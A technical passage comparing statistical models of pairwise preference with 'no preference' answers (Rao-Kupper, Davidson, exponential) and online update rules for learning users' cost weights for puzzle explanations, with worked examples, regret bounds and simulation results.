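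Seymour and Hernandez (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, used the Rao-Kupper model with human judges. They asked people with local knowledge which of two electoral wards had the higher rate or risk of honour-based abuse. Judges in an earlier study had complained of fatigue when they had to choose between similar wards, so the new survey let judges answer that the two were about equal. Judges gave this answer in 122 of 877 comparisons in South Yorkshire (13.9%) and 199 of 766 in Oxfordshire (26.0%). The thirty Sudoku players in Foschini and colleagues' study gave no-preference answers at similar rates. Overall rates like these can't show which tie model is right, because each model has a parameter that can be adjusted to match them.

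### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson (1970) started from the Choice Axiom and looked for a tie model that respects it. The odds between the two clear choices must then stay at exp(αd), as in Bradley-Terry. Davidson added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two clear choices, that is, to the square root of their product. With ν as the constant of proportionality, the three answers have probabilities in the ratio

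first : second : no preference = exp(αd/2) : exp(−αd/2) : ν,

and dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities themselves. Some papers write 2ν where this formula has ν.

The ratio means that "no preference" behaves like a third option whose utility is halfway between those of the two explanations, plus a fixed bonus of ln(ν)/α. The user perceives all three utilities with independent Gumbel errors and picks the option with the highest perceived utility. When the explanations' utilities differ by d, the third option is d/2 below the better explanation, before the bonus, while the worse explanation is d below it. No-preference answers therefore remain fairly common at gaps where wrong choices have almost disappeared. This might suit a user who treats the button as a compromise, but it is less plausible for someone who presses it only when they can't see a difference.

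*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists several convenient properties of Davidson's model. The parameter ν has no units, and two equally strong items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). If every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. The paper also extends the model to choices among three or more items, which would let a program show several explanations at once and accept ties among them.

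### The same tie rate at a gap of 1

To compare the shapes of the models, we set α = 1 and choose each tie parameter so that the user reports no preference with probability 0.368 at d = 1, as the exponential user with β = 1 does. This gives ε = 0.96 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1.31 for Davidson. For Glenn-David, we also give the normal error the same standard deviation as the logistic error (s = 1.81), which gives ε = 1.01. The fixed threshold can't be matched this way because its no-preference probability is always 0 or 1.

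| Utility gap | Exponential | Rao-Kupper | Glenn-David | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.448 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.213 | 0.244 | 0.298 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.097 |

The exponential model differs most from the others at small gaps. Its users always report no preference between two equally good explanations, whereas users in the three older models pick one of them more than half the time. As the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the rate of "no preference" answers drops by 39 percentage points in the exponential model. It barely changes in the older models, which fits the idea that people don't notice tiny differences.

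At wide gaps, Davidson's model has the highest no-preference rate. Its rate eventually falls like exp(−αd/2), half as fast as the rate in Rao and Kupper's model, which falls like exp(−αd). At a gap of 3, the Davidson user reports no preference more than four times as often as the exponential user. The Glenn-David rate eventually falls fastest because the normal distribution has thinner tails.

Each of these models has one parameter for ties. In the exponential model, β sets how fast the tie rate falls as the gap d grows, and the rate at d = 0 is always 1. In the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models, the tie parameter instead sets the rate at d = 0, and α determines how fast ties disappear at wide gaps. In these two models, ties can't be nearly certain between equals and rare elsewhere unless α changes too. With α = 1, a 95% tie rate at d = 0 implies a rate of 66% at d = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model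 and 89% in the Davidson model.

Chen and colleagues use both models in training language models and assume that equally good items tie half the time. In the notation here, this means αε = ln 3 (about 1.10) and ν = 2.

### Concavity in the weights

Concavity of the log-likelihood also matters for estimating the weights from the answers, because any local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum. The utility difference d is linear in the weights, so it is enough to check whether each answer's log-probability is concave in d.

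*A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) places the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models in larger families of models for ordered outcomes and notes that both are strictly log-concave. Rao-Kupper is the three-outcome case of a cumulative link model, which divides a single noisy scale at two points into "second", "tie" and "first". Davidson is the three-outcome case of an adjacent-categories model, which gives a simple formula for the odds between neighbouring outcomes. Glenn-David is also log-concave, because the normal density is log-concave.

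The exponential model fails the test because of the clear choices. The logarithm of its no-preference probability is −β|d|, which is concave, but the logarithm of a clear choice's probability is not. For example, if a user with α = β = 1 picks the first explanation, weights that put d at 0.88 give this answer a probability of 41%, and weights that put d at −0.88 give it 17%. Halfway between those weights, d is 0 and the probability is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. A concave function can't fall to minus infinity between two points where it is finite. Every clear choice therefore splits the space of possible weights into two regions, separated by an impassable boundary where d = 0.

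| Model | No preference at d = 0 | Ties at wide gaps | Bradley-Terry odds between clear choices | Concave log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 | None beyond ε | No, always the better one | Yes, but flat wherever the weights fit every answer |
| Glenn-David | 2Φ(ε/s) − 1 | Fall faster than any exponential | No | Yes |
| Rao-Kupper | tanh(αε/2) | Fall like exp(−αd) | No | Yes |
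| Davidson | ν/(2 + ν) | Fall like exp(−αd/2) | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential | 1 | Fall like exp(−βd) | Yes | No |

### A separate gate for each feature

All these models produce one answer for the whole pair. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, proposed a model that allows something like a tie on each feature separately. A language model compares two items, such as cover letters, names the features on which they differ, and states which item is stronger on each. Omitting a feature corresponds to a no-preference answer for that feature.

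Let g be the difference between the two items' scores on one feature. The rater mentions the feature with probability

P(mention) = 2cosh(g) / (2cosh(g) + exp(−γ)),

where γ measures how readily the rater mentions that feature at all. If the rater does mention it, the probability of naming the first item as stronger is 1/(1 + exp(−(g + b))), where b is a bias towards whichever item comes first. As in Guo and Sanner's simulation, one random step decides whether there is a verdict and another decides its direction.

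Davidson's model has the same structure. With α = 1, its probability of a clear choice is 2cosh(d/2) / (2cosh(d/2) + ν), and the direction then follows Bradley-Terry. Arnaudo and colleagues show that Davidson's model is a special case of their general model, which allows other functions in place of 2cosh(g). The general model reduces to Davidson's with a single feature, g/2 in place of g in the gate only, exp(−γ) = ν and no position bias. Rao and Kupper's model does not fit this structure, because the direction of its clear choices doesn't follow a logistic curve in d.

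The classical way to add position bias to Davidson's model is to increase the strength of whichever item comes first. This keeps the likelihood concave, but it makes ties most likely when the second item is slightly better rather than when the two are equal. Arnaudo and colleagues let the bias affect only the direction of the preference, so ties remain most likely between equal items, but the likelihood is no longer concave.

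They also tested a variant that is closer to the weighted sum used for explanations. The rater gives one overall verdict, which depends on the sum of the feature gaps, and cites the features that support it. On two sets of 100 student essays, with four language models as raters, using the gaps reduced the squared error in predicting citations by 3% to 23%, compared with knowing only how often the rater cites each feature. The gaps influence which features raters cite, but habit accounts for much of it. A program collecting such data from Sudoku players would have to ask which explanation they picked and why, which would make each query more work.

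### Choosing a model

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model are better starting points than the exponential model for estimating weights from answers that include ties, because their likelihoods are concave. Davidson's is the natural choice if a clear preference should mean the same thing with or without a no-preference button, for example when combining old forced-choice data with new data. Rao and Kupper's makes more sense if users report no preference because they can't perceive a difference. Pairs with wide utility gaps would help to decide between the two models, since their predictions differ most there. The fixed-threshold model is useful when answers contain almost no errors, but a single mistaken answer can rule out the user's true weights.

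A simulation only has to draw answers using known true weights, so the likelihood doesn't need to be concave. Guo and Sanner knew that others had extended Bradley-Terry to ties, but none of those extensions gave them the closed-form updates they wanted for learning, so they used a threshold for learning instead. Simulating the user didn't require these updates, so they could choose the exponential for its log-linear form.

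## Fitting the weights from clear choices

The program that learns the weights uses none of these tie models. In Foschini and colleagues' system, it skips every no-preference answer and makes a small correction to the weights after each clear choice. The correction is a multiple of the feature difference Δ, the features of the rejected explanation minus those of the chosen one:

new w = w + η · factor · Δ.

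The learning rate η scales each step. If the user picks the explanation with more facts and fewer constraints, Δ is negative for facts and positive for constraints, so the update penalises facts less and constraints more. The chosen explanation's utility advantage, w·Δ, rises by η · factor · |Δ|², where |Δ|² is the sum of the squared feature differences. An update therefore never lowers the chosen explanation's utility relative to the rejected one's.

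### Three rules for the factor

The preference perceptron always uses a factor of 1, so it takes the same step whether or not the current weights predicted the answer.

The structured perceptron, an older method from language processing, changes the weights only after a mistake. Its factor is 1 if the current weights gave a higher score to the explanation the user rejected (w·Δ < 0), and 0 otherwise.

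The third rule is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that make the user's answers most probable. With the choice steepness α fixed at 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the user's actual choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w·Δ)). Minus the logarithm of this probability is the loss

L = ln(1 + exp(−w·Δ)),

and its derivative with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −Δᵢ · exp(−w·Δ) / (1 + exp(−w·Δ)) = −Δᵢ / (1 + exp(w·Δ)).

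Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the factor is 1/(1 + exp(w·Δ)). This is the probability that the current weights assign to the opposite answer. An expected answer therefore barely changes the weights, while a very surprising one changes them almost as much as a perceptron step would.

Defresne and colleagues brought this rule to constructive preference elicitation and describe it as a smoothed structured perceptron. They also show that the preference perceptron is gradient descent on the loss −w·Δ, which has no minimum because larger weights in the right direction always reduce it.

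Take the two Sudoku explanations again, A with features (8, 1) and B with (4, 3). The program starts at weights (1, 1), where B costs 7 and A costs 9. If the user picks A, then Δ = (4 − 8, 3 − 1) = (−4, 2) and w·Δ = −2. With η = 0.1, one answer has these effects:

| Rule | Factor if the user picks A | New weights | Factor if the user picks B | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 1 | (1.4, 0.8) |
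| Structured perceptron | 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.88 | (0.65, 1.18) | 0.12 | (1.05, 0.98) |

At (0.6, 1.2), both explanations have a cost of exactly 6. After the maximum likelihood step, A has a cost of 6.36 and B has a cost of 6.12, so the program still narrowly ranks B first. If the user sees the same pair and picks A again, the preference perceptron moves to (0.2, 1.4), where A clearly ranks first. The structured perceptron doesn't change its weights, because a tie doesn't count as a wrong prediction. It can therefore stop on the boundary between two rankings, where the next small change may bring back the old ranking.

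The rules also differ in where the weights settle when the user's choices are noisy. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.25 per fact and 1 per constraint, so that with α = 1 the user picks A in 73% of clear choices. The average maximum likelihood step is proportional to 73% minus the program's probability for A. It shrinks to zero when the program also gives A 73%, which happens at w·Δ = 1, the user's true utility difference. The preference perceptron's average step is proportional to 73% minus 27%, whatever its current weights are. If the program kept asking about this pair, the perceptron's weights would grow without limit. In practice, the program changes the pair and tends to pick explanations that score similarly under its current weights. If the weights have drifted too far one way, the user's answers tend to push them back.

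### Online updates and refitting

An online program updates the weights once per answer and then discards the answer. This is fast, but the program uses the early answers while the weights are still poor and never returns to them. Oregon State University's *Week 5* lecture slides cover the standard perceptron, which updates only after mistakes. They list among its problems that the result depends on the order of the examples, that updates are often too bold, and that it does not converge when no weights fit all the data. The last problem is normal with people, who contradict themselves. The slides present logistic regression as a "soft" perceptron, and its formula is the same as that of the maximum likelihood rule here.

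The preference perceptron's factor never changes, so after any number of answers the weights are the starting weights plus η times the sum of all the feature differences. The same pairs and answers would give the same weights in any order. Order matters only because the current weights influence which pair comes next.

The alternative is to store all the answers and refit after each new one. Defresne and colleagues do this for maximum likelihood. After every answer, their program resets the weights to their initial values and makes four passes through the stored data, in batches of four answers. This takes little computation because there is only one weight per feature to fit. On routes with 20 stops, training took an average of 0.93 seconds per query, compared with 0.44 seconds for a Choice Perceptron that picked its pairs from the same pool.

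Stopping after four passes also prevents a problem with small data sets. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, multiplying those weights by 10 makes the answers even more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and a complete fit would make the weights grow without limit. With twelve features and only a few answers, such weights will usually exist. The number of passes and the learning rate then determine how large the weights get, so they are as much a part of the method as the likelihood is. A designer could instead make the stopping point explicit by adding a penalty for large weights.

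### A bound on regret

Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, proved a guarantee for the preference perceptron's update. Their algorithm, the Choice Perceptron, starts with every weight at zero and adds ηΔ after each choice. Foschini and colleagues took their update rule from it. The guarantee covers the regret of each query, defined as the true cost of the better of the two explanations shown minus the true cost of the best explanation available. After T queries, the expected average of these regrets is at most

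|w*| · √(2b/η + 4R²) / (κ√T) + 2R · |w*| · M / T,

where |w*| is the length of the vector of true weights. If the other quantities stay fixed as T grows, the first term shrinks like one over the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The bound rests on the following assumptions and definitions.

The user's utility must be a weighted sum of an explanation's features, with weights w* that don't change during the session. The length of any explanation's feature vector must also be at most R, so that a single update can't be arbitrarily large. Counts of facts and constraints in a finite puzzle meet this second condition.

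The proof assumes a **reasonable user**, who picks the better of two explanations more often than the worse one. Bradley-Terry users meet this condition, as do users with normally distributed errors, and the proof needs no formula for the probabilities. If p is the chance of choosing the better explanation and |d| is the true utility gap, the expected value of w*·Δ is p|d| − (1 − p)|d| = (2p − 1)|d|, which is never negative. Each answer therefore moves the learned weights, on average, in a direction that agrees with the true ones. A 10% rate of accidental clicks reduces this expected value but does not make it negative. A user who favours whichever grid is on the left could violate the condition when the two explanations have similar utility.

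**Informative queries.** At every query with a positive expected gain, that gain must be at least κ times the regret of the worse explanation shown, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the user with weights 0.25 and 1, suppose A is the best explanation available, with a cost of 3, and B is the alternative, with a cost of 4. The expected gain is 0.46 × 1 and the worse explanation's regret is 1, so κ can be at most 0.46. If the program instead shows two poor explanations with costs of 10 and 10.1, the expected gain is about 0.005 and the worse explanation's regret is 7.1, so κ can be at most about 0.0007. Since the bound divides by κ, one such query makes the bound more than a thousand times larger than it would be with κ = 1. M counts the queries with an expected gain of exactly zero. Dragone and colleagues argue that M is close to zero for their way of choosing pairs.

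**Limited agreement.** The constant b is an upper limit on the average expected value of w·Δ, which measures how strongly the program's current weights already agreed with the user's choices. The limit always exists for a given T, but it may grow with T. If the program asked about A and B forever and the user always picked A, w·Δ would rise by 20η per query, b would be about 10ηT, and the first term would stop shrinking. To keep b small, Dragone and colleagues choose pairs that score almost equally under the current weights.

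The proof uses the overlap between the learned and true weights, w*·w, and the length of the learned weights, |w|. The overlap grows by at least ηκ times the regret at each informative query. The squared length grows by at most 2ηb + 4η²R² per query on average, so the length grows no faster than √T. Because the overlap can't exceed |w*| · |w|, total regret also grows no faster than √T, and average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

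This argument does not require the learned weights to approach the true ones. If A and B are the only candidates and the user's true weights are 1 and 5, the perceptron's second step, to (0.2, 1.4), already brings regret to zero, although the ratio of the weights is 7 rather than 5. More picks of A would move the ratio further from 5 without changing regret.

The bound also differs from the relative regret in the experiments. It averages over the explanations shown during the session, including the early ones, and counts the better of the two in each pair. Relative regret scores the single explanation that the learned weights pick after training. The theorem also assumes a constant η, whereas Dragone and colleagues reselected η in their experiments at each query from the third onwards, using cross-validation on the answers so far to choose among seven values between 0.1 and 10. They report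 that this worked well empirically. The theorem is best read as an assurance that simple updates with noisy answers can work. It gives no usable estimate of how many queries a Sudoku player would need.

### Which rule does best in simulation

Defresne and colleagues compared the rules on two tasks. In the first, the program configures a computer described by seven components and a price. The features record which components the computer includes. In the second, the program plans a delivery-style route through 10 stops and may skip a stop for a penalty. The route features are four totals over the legs (such as distance and fuel) plus the total penalty. They trained the program on 50 route problems and tested it on 10 new ones.

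Each setting had 20 simulated users with different true weights, who each answered 100 queries. The researchers tuned the learning rates on a separate group of 10 users. They tested every update rule with two ways of choosing pairs, the Choice Perceptron's and their own, which picks from a pool of solutions generated in advance. The table gives relative regret after training and, in brackets, the number of queries needed to bring average regret below 10%.

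| Update rule | Computers, Choice Perceptron pairs | Computers, own pairs | Routes, Choice Perceptron pairs | Routes, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron, online | 6.6% (51) | 7.7% (67) | 2.7% (66) | 1.1% (29) |
| Structured perceptron, online | 14.6% (not reached) | 8.9% (69) | 12.1% (not reached) | 1.2% (22) |
| Maximum likelihood, online | 8.2% (90) | 4.9% (70) | 1.7% (39) | 0.6% (24) |
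| Maximum likelihood, refitted | 8.6% (47) | 2.2% (50) | 1.4% (25) | 0.5% (20) |

Refitted maximum likelihood has the lowest regret in three of the four columns. In the computer task with their own pairs, its regret is 2.2%, compared with 7.7% for the perceptron, and 80% of users are satisfied with the recommendation, compared with 45%. Online maximum likelihood beats the structured perceptron in every column, which supports the idea that a smooth factor is better than an abrupt one.

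The exception is the first column, which uses the Choice Perceptron's own pairs. There, the plain perceptron has lower regret on computers than either version of maximum likelihood. Its lead of 1.6 to 2 percentage points may be real, since the standard errors are 0.5 to 0.6 points, but it comes from only 20 users. Online maximum likelihood satisfied more of those users, 65% against 55%. So the ranking of the rules depends on how the program chooses its pairs.

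One reason may be how the researchers' own selection method measures uncertainty. It keeps 25 weight vectors with different random starting points and measures how much they disagree about a solution. The preference perceptron adds the same ηΔ to all 25 vectors, so the differences between them never change, and they disagree about any given solution as much after 100 answers as at the start. Under maximum likelihood, Δ is multiplied by a different factor for each vector, so their disagreement can shrink where the answers have settled a preference. This would explain why the perceptron does worse on computers with the new pairs. On routes it still does better with them, probably because that version also draws the two solutions from different clusters.

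The comparison favours maximum likelihood in one respect, because the simulated users made their clear choices by the Bradley-Terry model, which maximum likelihood fits. Foschini and colleagues' simulated users instead choose wrongly 10% of the time, however large the difference in utility. From 90% agreement, a Bradley-Terry program would estimate a utility difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, whether the true difference was 10 or 100. It would therefore underestimate the differences between a user's largest weights. It might still rank explanations well, but the results on computers and routes can't establish that.

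The last two rows of the table also differ in two ways. Refitting revisits old answers, and it makes four passes through them where the online version makes one. Defresne and colleagues didn't try an online version with several steps per answer or a refitted structured perceptron, either of which would help to separate the effects. They also tested the setwise max-margin method of Teso and colleagues, which turns each answer into a constraint and looks for the weights that satisfy the constraints by the widest margin. With its own choice of pairs, this method reached 4.9% regret on computers after 348 seconds of training, compared with 2.2% after 4 seconds for refitted maximum likelihood with the pool. It works only with yes-or-no features, so it can't handle counts of facts.

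In their experiments on explanations, Foschini and colleagues vary the pairs and the scaling of the features but always use the preference perceptron's update. Refitted maximum likelihood seems the obvious next thing to try, since the evidence from other tasks favours it and the extra computation is small compared with the time the solver needs to find two explanations.

### Why the scale of the features matters

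When the user picked A over B, the perceptron changed the fact weight by −0.4 and the constraint weight by 0.2. The fact weight moved twice as far only because the two explanations differ by four facts and two constraints, and the user may have been thinking only about constraints. A feature with large counts gets large weight changes, which the cost function then multiplies by the same large counts. If a designer recorded a feature in units ten times smaller, its values would be ten times larger, and one answer would shift its contribution to the cost a hundred times as much.

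A complete maximum likelihood fit would not have this problem, because the weights would adjust to cancel any change of units. A few gradient steps from a fixed starting point do not adjust the weights enough to do this, so Defresne and colleagues scaled the price of a computer and the values on the route map before learning.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by a typical large value. Foschini and colleagues tested three choices of divisor:

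- **An approximate worst value.** For each puzzle, the program takes every grid in which all cells but one are filled and finds the explanation of the last cell that makes the feature as large as possible. The divisor is the largest value found. This is the standard method, and the name for such a worst value is the nadir point.
- **A running maximum.** The divisor starts at 1 and rises whenever the program shows an explanation with a larger value.
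- **The maximum within the current pair.** The program divides by the larger of the two values in the query, or by 1 if both are zero.

Foschini and colleagues compared these three scaling methods with unscaled counts on Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles, with and without a rule that excludes some uninformative pairs. The approximate worst value led to significantly higher regret than the other settings, especially on logic-grid puzzles, whose features have a wider range. Unscaled counts did poorly when combined with the exclusion rule. The running maximum and the within-pair maximum gave the lowest regret. The within-pair maximum was best on average, and they used it in all their later experiments. The README of ML-KULeuven's code lists the approximate worst value, the weakest of the three methods, as the default.

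Foschini and colleagues attribute the standard method's failure to its tendency to overestimate, which makes the scaled features very small. That can only be part of the reason. If every feature were too small by the same factor, a larger learning rate would largely make up for it. Their search covered learning rates up to 10 but selected 0.1 and 0.5 for this method on both kinds of puzzle. It seems more likely that the method overestimates some features much more than others. The largest explanation of the last empty cell may use dozens of facts of one kind, while a count of adjacent row constraints can never exceed 1. The selected rates are uncertain, though, because the search used only four simulated users and three runs for each.

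In the within-pair version of the example, the larger fact count is 8 and the larger constraint count is 3, so A becomes (1, 0.33) and B becomes (0.5, 1). The scaled Δ is about (−0.5, 0.67), and with η = 0.1 the weights move from (1, 1) to (0.95, 1.07). The constraint weight now moves further than the fact weight. The step is also much smaller, and on the original counts the program still ranks B first, at a cost of 7 against 8.67 for A. Foschini and colleagues selected η = 0.5 for their full system when it could choose which cell to explain. At that rate, the first step would move the weights to (0.75, 1.33), and a second pick of A would put A ahead.

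With the finer features of the real system, within-pair scaling has a stronger effect. These are the main differences between A and B when the user picks A:

| Feature | A | B | Unscaled Δ | Scaled Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent facts with another digit | 8 | 2 | −6 | −0.75 |
| Distant facts with the same digit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjacent block constraints | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Adjacent row constraints | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
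| Distant block constraints | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Any feature that appears in only one of the two explanations gets a scaled difference of exactly 1 or −1, however large its count. Scaling therefore stops the six extra facts from dominating the update, and the program learns mainly from which kinds of facts and constraints each explanation uses. That may suit people who judge an explanation by the kind of reasoning it needs and pay little attention to how many parts it has, although the experiments that favoured this method used simulated users who do weigh the counts. The paper is slightly inconsistent about when to scale. Its printed formula leaves a count unscaled whenever the second explanation has none of that feature, while its text does so only when both have none, which is the rule used in the table.

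### Weights below zero

An update can make a weight negative. If the user picks A over B three times, the unscaled perceptron with η = 0.1 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), then (0.2, 1.4) and then (−0.2, 1.6). Online maximum likelihood takes smaller steps as its predictions improve, but it also makes the fact weight negative after eleven identical answers.

A negative weight is a serious fault when choosing explanations. As long as all weights are positive, the lowest-cost explanation contains nothing superfluous, since removing a superfluous item would reduce the cost. But if facts have a weight of −0.2, the solver can lower the cost by including every known fact in the grid, relevant or not. Negative weights are harmless in some other applications, such as Dragone and colleagues' trip-planning test, where the simulated users have negative weights for things they dislike.

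Foschini and colleagues define the weights as positive, but their update formula has no step that keeps them positive, and the README of their code doesn't mention one. For several versions of the system on Sudoku, the search selected η = 10 with within-pair scaling. With starting weights of 1, a single choice of A over B would then change the weights to (−4, 7.67). Either the code contains a safeguard that the paper leaves out, or the solver sometimes worked with negative weights.

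The loop would correct some of these errors by itself. If the solver shows an explanation full of irrelevant facts, the user will reject it, and the update will raise the weight of facts again. But this wastes a query on an absurd explanation, and if a weight turns negative at the last query, no later answer can correct it.

A simple safeguard is to reset negative weights to zero after each update. The regret bound still holds when the true weights are positive, because raising a negative weight to zero can't reduce the overlap w*·w and shortens the vector of learned weights, which preserves both halves of the proof. A tiny positive floor would be better in practice, because a weight of exactly zero puts no penalty on superfluous facts.

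Each weight can instead be multiplied by exp(ηΔᵢ) rather than increased by ηΔᵢ, so that no weight ever reaches zero. The first unscaled step in the example would then give (0.67, 1.22), close to the maximum likelihood result. Dragone and colleagues mention such exponentiated updates as a possible extension of their algorithm and its analysis. Exponentiated updates would also suit Foschini and colleagues' simulated users, whose true weights range from 0.01 to 100, because multiplying can cover that range in far fewer steps than adding.

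### A scale that changes with every query

Another difficulty is that the meaning of the weights changes from query to query if they apply to features scaled by the within-pair divisor. In the query with A and B, the program divides facts by 8 and constraints by 3, so equal weights make one constraint worth 8/3, or about 2.7, facts. In a query that compares 12 facts and 2 constraints with 5 facts and 3 constraints, the divisors are 12 and 3, so the same equal weights make one constraint worth 4 facts. Foschini and colleagues give no rule for converting the weights between queries.

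More plausibly, scaling affects only the update, and the solver applies the weights to the original counts. Foschini and colleagues write the cost that the solver minimises in terms of those counts. The solver also couldn't use a within-pair maximum when searching for the first explanation, because there is no pair yet. On this reading, each weight is always the amount that one more fact or constraint adds to the cost. Scaling gives each feature its own learning rate, η divided by the larger of the pair's two counts for that feature, so the rate changes from query to query. An update still improves the chosen explanation's position on the original counts, since w·Δ rises by η times the sum of the Δᵢ² terms, each divided by that feature's larger count.

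But the regret bound no longer applies. Suppose a user's true weights are 1 per fact and 1.5 per constraint. B has the lower weighted total, 8.5 compared with 9.5 for A, so the user correctly picks B. The unscaled Δ is (4, −2), and its dot product with the true weights is 4 − 3 = 1, so the update is a step in a good direction. The scaled Δ is (0.5, −0.67), and its dot product is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A correct answer has therefore moved the learned weights against the true ones, which the proof assumes can't happen on average with a reasonable user. Fixed divisors avoid this problem because the update is then an ordinary perceptron step on features in different units. The running maximum has nearly the same advantage, since it stops changing once the largest values have appeared.

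The method with the best experimental results therefore has the least theoretical support, and it beat the running maximum only on average. The running maximum would be a reasonable choice for anyone who wants to interpret the learned weights or compare them between users. The researchers have kept looking for alternatives. *From CP Modeling to Preference Elicitation in HMLV Assembly Problems* (Foschini, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) moves preference elicitation from puzzles to factory scheduling, where the features range from hours of production time to the number of robots. The accompanying code, ML-KULeuven's *HMLV*, includes within-pair scaling, the standard method and a new method called SNOW.

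## Fitting the weights when some answers are no preference

The programs of Defresne and colleagues and of Foschini and colleagues skip every no-preference answer. This may distort the weights, depending on why users give that answer.

### Dropping the no-preference answers

Under the exponential model and Davidson's model, the answers that state a preference still follow Bradley-Terry for every pair. A Bradley-Terry fit to those answers alone is therefore unbiased, even though dropping ties removes more pairs with similar scores than pairs with very different scores.

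The clear choices of Rao-Kupper users look too decisive, with odds of

(1 + exp(α(ε + d))) / (1 + exp(α(ε − d))).

When the utility difference d is small, the logarithm of these odds is about 2/(1 + exp(−αε)) times αd, and when d is large, it exceeds αd by nearly αε. With α = 1 and ε = 0.96, a program that drops ties overestimates small differences by 45%. This hardly affects the ranking of explanations, because all the weights grow by a similar factor.

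The lost information matters more. A choice of A over B suggests that a constraint weighs more than two facts, and a tie suggests that it weighs about as much as two. In an example where a fact has weight 1, α = β = 1 in the exponential model, and the constraint weight c is initially equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a choice of A puts 98% of the probability above 2, but spreads it almost evenly from about 3 to 10. A no-preference answer puts 96% between 0.5 and 3.5.

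Dropping ties is worst for features that the user doesn't care about. If distant facts make no difference to someone, every pair that differs only in distant facts gets a no-preference answer. A program that ignores these answers can learn about the weight for distant facts only from pairs that also differ in something else. Until it gets such pairs, it keeps the starting weight of 1 and avoids distant facts even though the user doesn't mind them.

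### The likelihood of all three answers

The direct way to use the ties is to fit the exponential model itself. Write m for w·Δ, the utility advantage that the current weights give to the chosen explanation. After a no-preference answer, either explanation can take the place of the chosen one, since only |m| matters. Minus the log-probability of each answer is

no preference: β|m|,

clear choice: ln(1 + exp(−αm)) − ln(1 − exp(−β|m|)).

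The total loss is the sum of the losses from all answers. A tie adds a convex, V-shaped penalty that pulls the two utilities together with the same force however close they already are. A clear choice adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and a second term that becomes infinite at m = 0.

This second term is a wall that small gradient steps can't cross. Suppose the program starts from weights (1, 1), where B is better by 2, and the user picks A. Then Δ = (−4, 2) and m = −2. With α = β = 1, the update again adds η · factor · Δ to the weights, and for negative m the factor is

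1 − 1/sinh(|m|).

The factor is positive at m = −2, so the weights move towards A. It falls to zero when sinh(|m|) = 1, at m = −0.88. Past that point it is negative, so the weights move back. The table shows how this fit progresses with η = 0.01, alongside the same fit using Davidson's model with ν = 1.31.

| Gradient steps | m, exponential model | m, Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
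| 5 | −1.37 | −1.27 |
| 10 | −1.03 | −0.62 |
| 15 | −0.92 | −0.06 |
| 20 | −0.89 | 0.42 |

The exponential fit stalls near weights (0.78, 1.11), which still rank B first. More picks of A deepen this minimum without moving it. At these weights, the gap between A and B is the one at which this user is most likely to pick the worse explanation, so the fit implies that picking A was a mistake.

With larger steps, the outcome depends on where each step happens to land. With η = 0.1, the first step takes m to −0.55 and the second returns it to −2.00. With η = 0.2, the first step crosses the wall and takes m to 0.90.

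Thirty clear choices, each with its own wall, can divide a space of twelve weights into as many as 142 million regions if the weights may have either sign. The loss is convex inside each region, so each region can have its own minimum. A practical remedy is to fit plain Bradley-Terry to the clear choices first, then start the full-likelihood fit from those weights. This puts most of the answers on the right side of their walls, but not necessarily all.

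Davidson's model avoids the problem. Its losses are

no preference: ln(2cosh(αm/2) + ν) − ln ν,

clear choice: ln(2cosh(αm/2) + ν) − αm/2.

Both are finite and smooth everywhere, and jointly convex in the weights and ln ν, so a program can learn the weights and how readily the user reports ties at the same time. In the table, the fit passes through zero at the sixteenth step.

The two models also respond differently to a tie. If the user reports no preference between A and B, one exponential step with η = 0.1 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), where A and B score exactly the same. If the user then picks either of them, the loss is infinite. The Davidson step moves the weights to (0.89, 1.05), about a third as far as it would if the user had chosen A. Chen and colleagues show that the gradient factor for a tie in Davidson's model is the factor for a clear choice minus one half. The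 tie factor shrinks to zero as the two utilities approach each other.

In either model, shrinking all the weights towards zero can reduce the loss from ties, because it makes every pair of explanations look equal. Only the clear choices prevent this, so a session with many ties and few clear choices needs a fixed scale or a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values.

### Half a win for each side

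A program that can only fit a Bradley-Terry model can count each tie as half a choice of the first explanation and half a choice of the second. The two half-losses add up to ln(2cosh(αm/2)), which is Davidson's loss for a tie with ν = 0, apart from the constant. The loss for a clear choice is also Davidson's with ν = 0. Counting half-wins is therefore the same as fitting Davidson's model on the assumption that ties almost never happen. When ties do happen, the fit accounts for them by making the utilities too similar.

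Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the size of this error for Rao-Kupper users. With α = 1 and C = cosh(ε), a complete Bradley-Terry fit to a pair with true difference d arrives at

d + ln((1 + C·exp(−d)) / (C + exp(−d))).

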